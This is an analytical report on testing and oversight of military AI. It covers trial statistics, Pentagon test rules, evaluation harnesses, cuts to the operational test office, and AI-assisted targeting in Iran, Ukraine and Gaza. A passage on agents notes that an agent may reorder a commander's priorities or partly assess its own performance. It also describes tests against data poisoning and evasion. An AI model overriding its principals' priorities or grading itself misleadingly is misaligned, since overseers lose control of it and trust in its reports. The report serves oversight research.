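Making trials representative causes more trouble. No number of desert trials can show how a tool will perform in snow. To show 99 percent reliability in each of 12 combinations of terrain, weather and sensor, testers need 12 × 299 trials, or 3,588. Combinatorial testing reduces the load by choosing trials in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once. With three terrains, two kinds of weather and two sensors, six combinations are enough. This method is good for finding faults, but it doesn't measure reliability in the six combinations left out.

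Testers need a red team as well as a large sample, because an enemy can deliberately create the situations in which a tool fails. If a tool fails on one vehicle in a hundred because of a particular kind of netting, an enemy who finds this out will put the netting on every launcher. The 99 percent success rate from the trials will then no longer predict how the tool performs.

### Why each update reopens the question

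Retraining can change answers that used to be right, so the 299 successes are evidence about only the old version unless testers have reason to think the new one behaves the same way. With four updates a year, a full retest each time would take 1,196 trials. To fit 299 trials into the Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new models, testers would have to run ten every day.

Engineers can do part of this testing quickly with stored data. They can run both versions on 10,000 old images and have people study only the images on which the answers differ. If there are 40, one analyst can review them in a morning. But developers who repeatedly see results from the same test will start to tune the model to it, even if they don't mean to. Tests on stored images also don't measure how operators will respond to an update that, for instance, makes the tool right more often but gives its errors higher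 confidence scores.

### DoD Manual 5000.101

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) contains the main American rules for operational trials of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies throughout the department, including to secret systems. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information service, explains that manuals of this kind set out what programs must do, while guidebooks show practitioners how to do it in detail.

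The program manager, who runs the purchase, has to get testers the data rights they need and access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. Without those rights in the contract, a vendor could refuse access. The manager must also plan how to keep the model up to date and define in advance which changes after fielding will require a new test.

The services' operational test agencies plan and run the trials. They must keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. It should include cases similar to the training data, cases unlike it, and some false or faulty inputs. The agencies should add to the set over time. For the launcher tool, they could add pictures of each new kind of camouflage as soon as intelligence staff find it.

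The agencies must also test whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its normal limits, and whether they notice and react to unexpected behaviour. Measuring the model's accuracy is therefore not enough. Separate teams handle live-fire testing, which began with shooting at vehicles to see whether their crews would survive. These teams must test AI systems against data poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information from the model.

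After fielding, testers support monitoring that can detect changes in the incoming data, raise an alarm and return the system to an earlier version.

These requirements are sensible, and several address failures described earlier, such as Maven's trouble with snow. But the manual doesn't specify a minimum accuracy or a number of trials. Each program defines what counts as an adequate test, so a program under time pressure can set an easy standard. The independent test set also draws on existing planning scenarios, which may not include the location of the next war.

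The largest gap is in the scope. The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, which includes language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The department intended to add them when test procedures matured. In the Maven Smart System, the software that labels a truck falls within the rules, but a language model that ranks the truck as a target does not. (The manual does mention hallucinations as something test plans should allow for, an odd detail given that exclusion.)

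The operational test office (DOT&E) lists the manual on an undated web page, *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, as one of five that accompany the department's general instruction on operational testing. The listing is only weak evidence that the manual is still in force, and it doesn't show whether programs follow it. War on the Rocks reports that a department board can now waive testing requirements that don't come from a statute. Much of the manual is department policy, so the board may be able to waive those parts.

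### What changes with agents

A launcher detector gives one answer per image, so a tester can count the correct ones. An agent that tracks ships for a naval task group might query 40 sources, use its conclusions from the day before and hand part of the job to another agent. Richard and colleagues examined how well existing test methods would work for such agents. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mainly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

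Three of the assumptions concern whether testers can specify the system's behaviour, inputs and connected tools beforehand. The ship-tracking agent picks its own inputs. If testers jam a radar, the agent may turn to other sensors, and the testers can't easily tell whether a worse result came from the jamming or from the agent's choice of sources. The agent also decides where the picture has gaps, so it partly assesses its own performance.

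Testers assume that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process, and the sample-size formula relies on the same assumption. But an agent's early steps affect its later ones, so small differences grow. Memory is a harder problem. Testers can wipe it before each trial to keep the trials independent, but then they're testing an agent without the memory it will have at sea. If they leave the memory in place, each trial changes the agent used in the next one.

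Testers also assume that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change. The ship-tracking agent mixes its own guesses with real observations when it hands over to the next watch, and its behaviour shifts as the guesses build up. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a retest. The last stability assumption is that the objective stays fixed. An agent may reorder a commander's priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it misread the commander's intent, and an outside observer can't tell which.

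The remaining two assumptions are that tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole, and that a person can supervise the result. Richard and colleagues give the example of a planning agent that delegates the supply, strike and reconnaissance plans to three other agents. Each plan could be sound, yet the three could rest on different timetables. Testing the agents separately would not reveal the fault. Testing the whole assembly is also difficult, because results vary from one run to the next. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this ordinary variation.

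They propose an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that the test evidence applies in the field. They think the argument is the weak part for agents. An agent could pass many tests, and program staff could still not know what it will do at sea.

A narrow claim about what an agent will do is easier to defend. One example is the claim that an agent will maintain a list of ships in one sea area and never issue an order. Software can block orders outright, which settles the second part. For the first part, testers can run each scenario many times, grade the agent's steps as well as the final list, and report how much the runs vary. The approval can then expire on a set date or whenever someone adds a tool, and a named person can take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty.

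Grading the path an agent takes is a lot of work because a single run may contain hundreds of steps, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues review research showing that these judges change their verdicts when someone rewords the grading instructions. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised the rate of false positives by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would therefore use such judges to sort runs for human review, not to certify a system.

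They reason mostly from the properties of agents, without an experiment measuring how large each problem is in practice. Classified programs may have solutions that don't appear in public documents. The analysis also leaves open how to test whether a person can supervise an agent, which matters a great deal when officials promise human oversight. Still, their point about memory and independence holds regardless of the effect's size, because the formula for counting trials is meaningless for a system that changes from one trial to the next.

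### Vendors' benchmarks and Mystic Depot

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. War on the Rocks criticises the Pentagon's "rent-a-bench" approach of relying on vendors' benchmarks instead of owning its own. The vendor then chooses the tasks, and its model may have seen some of them in training. A model that can answer 60 percent of new questions but has memorised the answers to 30 percent of the benchmark would score 72 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* likewise says the department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses.

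DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, asked industry for an alternative called Mystic Depot. It is an evaluation harness, which is software that gives a model tasks, records what it does and scores the results. Because the harness stays the same, testers can plug in each new model and compare it with the last.

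The two offices also wanted methods for building government-defined benchmarks at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), the benchmarks had to resist gaming, adapt as models change, and use open models to set a fair baseline. Defense News correspondent Peck reported that the harness also had to simulate failing networks, run automated attacks on the models and avoid favoring any vendor or design.

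The most useful requirement is to compare people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. All three scores matter because, in the pooled experiments in the previous section, people with AI usually beat people alone but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The Air Force published no score for people and AI together in DASH-3.

Such a comparison takes many people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 80 and 90 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, testers need about 200 independent decisions in each group. The software can make its 200 decisions in minutes. The human groups need more than 200, because decisions by the same crew resemble one another. Crews also learn from a scenario, so testers can't simply repeat it with the tool switched on. They have to assign crews to the groups at random or vary the order.

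Companies had until 24 March to respond. Press accounts of the call describe what the two offices wanted to buy but name no winner, so Mystic Depot is evidence of what the government knows it lacks, not of any ability to test. In an earlier attempt, Freeman, Adams and colleagues worked on a test harness for the Pentagon's operational test office, described in *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024). The office's directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies sponsored that work, and the department abolished the directorate in 2025.

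On the civilian side, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now tests models on private data in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Keeping the data private makes it harder for vendors to train on the answers. A good score still doesn't show whether a model will work in military operations, because the test includes neither a military crew nor an enemy.

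### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had reached troops with serious faults. The services run most trials themselves, and the office reviews their test plans and results so that no service is the only judge of its own program.

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he justified the cuts in his memo as a way to eliminate redundant and non-essential functions that no statute required, reduce bureaucratic overhead and save $300 million a year. He also said the changes would make the armed forces more lethal and ready. The table shows the authorised civilian posts in GAO's June 2026 audit, *Weapon Systems Testing*,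 with totals added.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different sizes for the same cut. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office fell from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, or by 76 percent, a figure that also comes from GAO's audit. The 126 posts are 37 more than the table lists, and the table's lack of a row for the abolished emerging technologies directorate may explain part of the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss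 of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reported a fall from about 94 staff to 46, or roughly half. That count has a different base because it includes military personnel; the 46 are 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter that puts the staff reduction at about 74 percent, without showing the calculation.

All the accounts give 30 civilians after the cut, but they differ on the number before it. By the lowest starting count, the civilian workforce shrank by about two-thirds. These percentages exclude the 100 to 200 contractors, many of them analysts, whose work the order also ended.

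Part of the loss was temporary. The number of civilian posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026, though Defense News dates this to September 2025. Cyber assessment was almost back to its old size, which helps with the attacks described earlier. Land warfare had five of its 19 posts.

The number of programs under oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) counted a drop from 251 to 152. The counts probably differ because they were taken at different times, since DOT&E's *Publications* page offers both a dated public list and a restricted version that the office updates weekly. Some programs left the list for reasons such as finished testing, cancellation or a merger, and others because the office decided that they no longer needed oversight. Even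 with the shorter list, the number of programs per civilian post in GAO's table rose from about 3 to nearly 6 in June 2025, before the recovery in staffing brought it down to about 4.

The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed the database, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. They also worried that the services could avoid operational tests by buying through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs.

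GAO's evidence shows a greater risk that weapons will reach warfighters with undocumented faults, but it doesn't identify a weapon that did, and much of it comes from staff who had just lost colleagues. DOT&E's acting head gave a more positive account in the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that it had continued to ensure adequate testing. The department could have settled some of this with its own analysis, but by May 2026 it still hadn't submitted the overdue report Congress had requested on the effects of the cut.

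More staff alone wouldn't be enough. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the department's test policies, including bringing testers in earlier, testing in repeated rounds and consulting users throughout. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five, and rejected one. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, wrote in August 2026 that the department had carried out none of the 13.

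Outsiders also have less information. On 30 July 2026 the test office removed the links to 25 years of public annual reports, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has archived them. A defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a secure network to limit access to authorised people, though many of the old web addresses still worked. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of each annual report, but the next report may be open only to people with a military access card.

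## What wartime use shows

Much of what outsiders know about military AI comes from wars, because there are fewer testers and fewer public test results. Wartime use involves a real enemy and real fatigue, which no trial fully reproduces. But it has no comparison group, and the armed forces that hold the data can choose which results to publish.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, oversaw the American part, Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Department of War briefing transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) put the total at more than 13,000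 by 6 April, the 38th day.

These official figures count targets, not munitions, and a struck target may survive. Caine said US forces had used tens of thousands of munitions in the first two days. The fact sheet lists bombers, ships, drones and rocket launchers but doesn't mention AI.

Officials described AI's role separately. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported that he named no system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that other senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, also credited Maven by name.

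The Pentagon released usage figures but declined to give specific examples of what Maven had produced, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Classified use rose 89 percent in a month. At one point, daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write. Those tokens could have been for target lists, summaries of intelligence reports or small office programs, so the total is a poor measure of Maven's effect on the strikes.

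How Maven saves time is easier to establish. Staff select an object that the image software has labelled, compare the distance, fuel and time for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, and can then send the order from the same screen. Stanley said people used to move this information by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation. His percentages are from memory, but software can plausibly speed up the work he describes.

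Accounts of what Claude did conflict. The Decoder relayed a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them. According to War on the Rocks, CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. But a New York Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. That version fits best with Manson's point that language models don't find Maven's targets in imagery. The figure of roughly 1,000 may come from confusing the targets that software suggested with those that US forces struck.

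The size of the gain is uncertain too. CSIS called the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. War on the Rocks put the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If "more than double" means two or three times, the United States was already striking several hundred targets a day in 2003, so the tenfold increase can't be in strikes. It may be in how fast staff can process targets. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models add a further fivefold gain in speed. That would turn 1,000 targets a day into 5,000, the figure War on the Rocks attributes to Project Maven, though not as a count of strikes on Iran.

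### How long a target gets

A day has 86,400 seconds. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 is one every 17. But a staff doesn't have to check targets one after another. If $k$ teams work in parallel on $N$ targets, each team has

$$t=\frac{86{,}400\,k}{N}\ \text{seconds per target}$$

| Targets in a day | One team | 10 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
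| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 3 minutes | 14 minutes |

CENTCOM has not published the number of teams, so outsiders can't tell which column applies.

Even the last column may be too low for the first day, because much of the checking can happen before a war. Caine described months, and in some cases years, of planning against these targets. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that fixed sites usually come from lists that CENTCOM has built over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at the sites again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Fifty teams working eight hours a day for the 30 days before the war would have had 12 hours for each of the first 1,000 targets.

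Other targets get no such preparation. On 8 April Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets had emerged in real time, LatestLY reported. That averages about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. Five teams would have had a little over an hour per target if the targets appeared at regular intervals and stayed in place. If a missile launcher drives off after ten minutes, a team has much less time, however many teams are on duty.

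The rate also doesn't measure how reviewers use their time. A reviewer can spend twelve hours comparing a building with an outdated database entry and still be confident in a wrong answer.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

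The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that builders had put up walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times but did not correct its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates.

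Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified the target. In early accounts, officials told the New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause, and former officials told Albergotti that the people who build target lists were at fault. The former officials said a closer comparison of satellite images or an ordinary web search could have prevented the strike.

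Bloomberg's September investigation complicated this. Officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry said that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven. They also blamed outdated intelligence, a rushed final stage of planning, and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the site.

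According to the officials, staff entered the strike site into Maven with its old military label, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but investigators didn't know why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

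Palantir and the officials could both be right. These accounts describe people who trusted the software to make a check that it didn't make, which is a form of automation bias. None of them describes a model that mistook a school for a naval base. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies, which suggests that software could have made the missing check.

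The time savings are harder to judge after Minab. People involved in the inquiry said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some of the hours saved had probably been spent copying data between systems, but in others, someone looking at the file might have noticed a football pitch on a supposed naval base and questioned the target. The public accounts don't show how much of the time saved was copying and how much was time in which someone might have caught an error.

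The evidence for Maven's role consists of what unnamed officials told reporters about an unpublished inquiry. The Pentagon had released no findings after more than 120 days, so in July the Associated Press published its own reconstruction, which ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). In October advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to hold the findings until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The most authoritative public finding comes from a United Nations fact-finding mission, which concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. That finding concerns the duty to verify, which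 is the same whether or not a staff uses AI.

### Ukraine's terminal guidance

In Ukraine, the best-documented use of AI is the narrow job of guiding a small explosive drone to its target after the pilot loses the video link. Both sides attack vehicles and soldiers with these drones, which pilots steer by video. Jamming can cut the link, and so can a hill or a line of trees when the drone descends. The pilot then loses the picture in the last few seconds, when aiming matters most.

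Terminal guidance covers those seconds. The pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, so the software on the drone only has to track it. The software stores how that patch of the image looks and searches each new frame for the best match. If the match drifts left of centre, the flight controller steers left until it is central again. At 20 metres a second, a drone that loses its link 300 metres from the target flies the last 15 seconds on its own.

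The best-known figures on the gain from autonomous navigation come from Bondar's (2025) CSIS study, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She reported that it raises the share of drones that successfully engage a target from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. On average, that would cut the number of drones needed per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. These ranges are broad, and they don't come from a trial that compared flights with and without autonomous navigation against similar targets.

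Other accounts report higher success rates for ordinary drones. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated for the British research institute RUSI that 20 to 40 percent of such drones reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team on the Ukrainian side, put his team's hit rate at 43 percent in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), or between 20 and 30 percent if he counted the missions his team had to turn down. A rate of 75 percent is less than double Jajcay's 43 percent but five times a base rate of 15 percent.

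It also matters which flights the rate includes. The chance of a hit is

$$P(\text{hit})=P(\text{reaches the target area})\times P(\text{hit, once there})$$

and terminal guidance improves only the second factor. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough for the pilot to mark a target, and 20 of those hit by hand. Perfect guidance would raise the hits to 60 and no further, since the other 40 broke down, met a jammer too early or never found anything. A rate of 80 percent per launch therefore requires that at least 80 in 100 get that far. If the figure covers only drones that had already locked on, nobody should compare it with a rate for all launches.

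Operators report limits that guidance doesn't remove. One is camouflage, which the drone maker Ihor Matviyuk described. In Jajcay's experience, wind, rain, snow and fog often kept drones on the ground, and most lacked cameras for night flying. Smoke can hide a marked vehicle long enough for the software to lose it or pick up a similar one beside it. Once the link is gone, the pilot can't correct the mistake or call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

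Drones can also resist jamming without AI. Both armies now fly drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, which no jammer can affect. The fibre adds weight and can snag, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. If a unit received both fibre-optic and AI-guided drones and its hit rate rose, it couldn't credit the whole rise to AI.

A hit may also change little. Jajcay wrote that most of his team's successful attacks were on targets that another weapon, such as a mortar, had already struck. He estimated that only a single-digit percentage of missions did something no other weapon could have done. His account covers one team over about six months, in a war where equipment changes quickly.

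### Israel's target lists in Gaza

Israel's AI systems help its army decide whom and what to attack. According to Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists, the Gospel recommends buildings as targets, and Lavender scores people by how closely they resemble known militants.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's general staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system produced 100 in a day. That is 730 times the earlier rate. An increase that large may reflect a wider definition of a target as well as faster software. In November 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said they had struck more than 12,000 targets in 27 days, or about 440 a day.

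The error rate and review times come from one investigation, *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for it. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The army approved wide use of the list after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people by hand and found that about 90 percent had ties to Hamas. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. Officers described that check as mainly making sure the target was a man.

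At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking the target's sex would remove the women among them but none of the men. According to the officers, those men included police, civil defence workers and people who shared a name or a phone with a militant.

The 10 percent figure is less reliable than it looks. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 7 to 14 percent. The sample also doesn't correct for mistakes in the intelligence the checkers used to decide who belonged to Hamas. The error rate also depends on the cut-off score for putting someone on the list, which officers told Abraham that commanders had lowered when they wanted more targets. A lower cut-off adds people who resemble militants less, so the error rate on the longer list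 was probably higher than in the sample.

The IDF disputed the account in a statement to the Guardian in April 2024, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the requirements of international law and IDF directives.

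Part of the dispute may be over words, since software that cross-references sources can also rank people. An officer who led an AI centre in Israel's signals intelligence unit had described software of roughly that kind in a public lecture in 2023. But the IDF and the officers also disagree about how carefully analysts checked the names, and outsiders would need the review logs and the sample to settle that. The six officers' accounts of the same procedure are serious evidence that it existed in their units, but not that every unit followed it.

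### Output, accuracy and military effect

The best-supported claim about all three wars is that forces using AI struck many targets. Official counts support it for Iran and Gaza, and the volume of bombing is hard to fake. How much AI contributed is less certain, because the number of targets a force can strike in a day also depends on its aircraft, munitions and control of the air. For example, a force with 1,000 missiles can strike only about 1,000 targets, even if its staff has approved 5,000.

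Accuracy rates have to be read alongside the number of strikes, because a force that uses AI to strike more targets can make more mistakes even as its error rate falls. Suppose a force strikes 3,000 targets without AI and 2 percent are wrong, while with AI it strikes 13,000 and 1 percent are wrong. Its error rate has halved, but the number of mistaken strikes has risen from 60 to 130. An official who said that AI had made the strikes more precise and a monitoring group that said civilian harm had gone up could both be telling the truth.

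*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced Maven in Somalia, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. This undercuts claims that Maven made strikes safer, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. The number of strikes rose in the same period, and policy changes also contributed, according to Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*. A fairer test would compare deaths per strike with and without Maven, for similar targets under the same rules.

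Outsiders also learn of some errors much more readily than others. Reporters and investigators spent months on Minab because the missiles killed more than a hundred children in a school with its own website. If a missile destroys an empty warehouse because of an outdated label, the mistake may never be counted. The known errors are therefore a minimum, and CENTCOM has published no error rate for the 13,000 targets.

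Military effect is the hardest result to attribute to AI. Caine said that by the second week of the war, Iranian drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent and ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Strikes on launchers probably explain much of the decline, but Iran may also have run short of missiles or held some back, and Israel was bombing at the same time. Many of the fixed sites had been on American target lists for years, so CENTCOM would have struck a good number of them without Maven, perhaps more slowly. Only CENTCOM could estimate how much slower the strikes would have been and how much the delay would have mattered.

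Ukraine's drones are the most promising case for a proper comparison because units fly many similar missions and record them on video. A brigade could switch on terminal guidance for a random half of its flights and count the hits per launch. If the true hit rates were 43 and 75 percent, about 35 flights in each group would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It would need more flights if the same few pilots flew them all. A busy brigade could finish the test in days. CENTCOM can't make a similar comparison for Maven's role on the first day of the war, because it can't repeat that day without the system.

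## Who is responsible: rules, offices and staff

Before the Minab strike, some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, a task that Palantir didn't consider its responsibility. If everyone assumes a check is someone else's job, it may not happen. To prevent this, armed forces write rules that assign such checks, set up offices to oversee them and train people to carry them out.

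### Five principles and a stop button

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. The table applies each to software that finds missile launchers in drone video.

| Principle | What it asks for | A question about the launcher tool |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for how they develop and use AI | Who answers for a strike on a lorry that the tool called a launcher? |
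| Equitable | Deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | Does it mislabel lorries more often in regions missing from the training images? |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods and data | Which model version and images produced this label? |
| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | In which terrain and weather has anyone measured its accuracy? |
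| Governable | The ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to switch off a misbehaving system | How can a unit stop using its output in the middle of an operation? |

Testers can't pass or fail a system on "governable" until engineers turn the word into something measurable. For a hypothetical uncrewed patrol boat, the engineers would first list behaviour nobody wants, such as steering towards a ferry. They would then require the engines to cut out within, say, three seconds of an operator pressing a stop button. The button has to work even if the navigation software has frozen, so its signal would go to a separate computer. If the radio fails, the boat must move clear of shipping before it stops. The drone boats that idled in the Navy's May 2025 trial show why this last requirement matters.

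In the test, an operator presses the button at random moments while engineers freeze the software or weaken the radio signal. If the engines stop in time in all 59 independent trials, the result supports 95 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence.

The operator also has to notice that something is wrong. If that takes 20 seconds and the boat travels at 15 metres a second, it covers 345 metres before the engines stop, and only 45 of those fall within the three seconds the requirement covers. Testers should therefore introduce faults without warning and time how long the crew takes to react as well as how long the button takes to stop the engines.

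A program manager puts the requirement for the button in the contract, an independent agency runs the test, and a commander decides who may press the button. If the program manager omits the requirement, the builder has no duty to supply the button and the testers have no standard to apply.

Responsible AI is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. A 2021 memorandum from the deputy secretary gave it six tenets, covering governance, warfighter trust, the product life cycle, requirements, the wider research and industrial base, and the workforce. The 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway divided the work into 64 tasks. Its stated purpose was to speed adoption, because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

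The tenets carry less weight than a formal rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's 2026 review of Responsible AI, told NPR that they came in a memo, not a formal instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). She added that the department had signalled that its staff should implement them.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense has a binding rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive covers both types but excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that a person steers all the way to the target.

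Under this definition, a Ukrainian-style drone is semi-autonomous if it follows a tank that the pilot has marked, and autonomous if it searches an area and attacks any tank it finds. Both versions could have identical hardware, so a software update could move a weapon from one category to the other.

Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The United States told a United Nations meeting in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every situation. A commander might exercise judgement by choosing where to release a weapon, how long it operates and what it targets. Letting a weapon operate for 30 minutes may be acceptable over a desert where only enemy tanks are moving, but may not be over a town.

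The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. A commander can judge whether the weapon will do this only by knowing how it performs in that area. Owen Daniels of CSET argued in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that appropriate judgement depends on understanding a system's operating boundaries through development, testing and training.

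Most autonomous weapons need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, the under secretary for research and engineering in the first, and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They consider whether the design allows appropriate judgement, whether realistic tests support it, and whether lawyers have reviewed it.

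Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review. The department doesn't publish the results, so outsiders can't judge how strict the senior review is.

Decision-support software such as Maven also falls outside the senior review, because it recommends targets and people order the strikes. Staff who approve 1,000 recommendations an hour with little checking may exercise less judgement than a commander who releases an autonomous weapon over a desert, yet the directive requires senior review only for the weapon.

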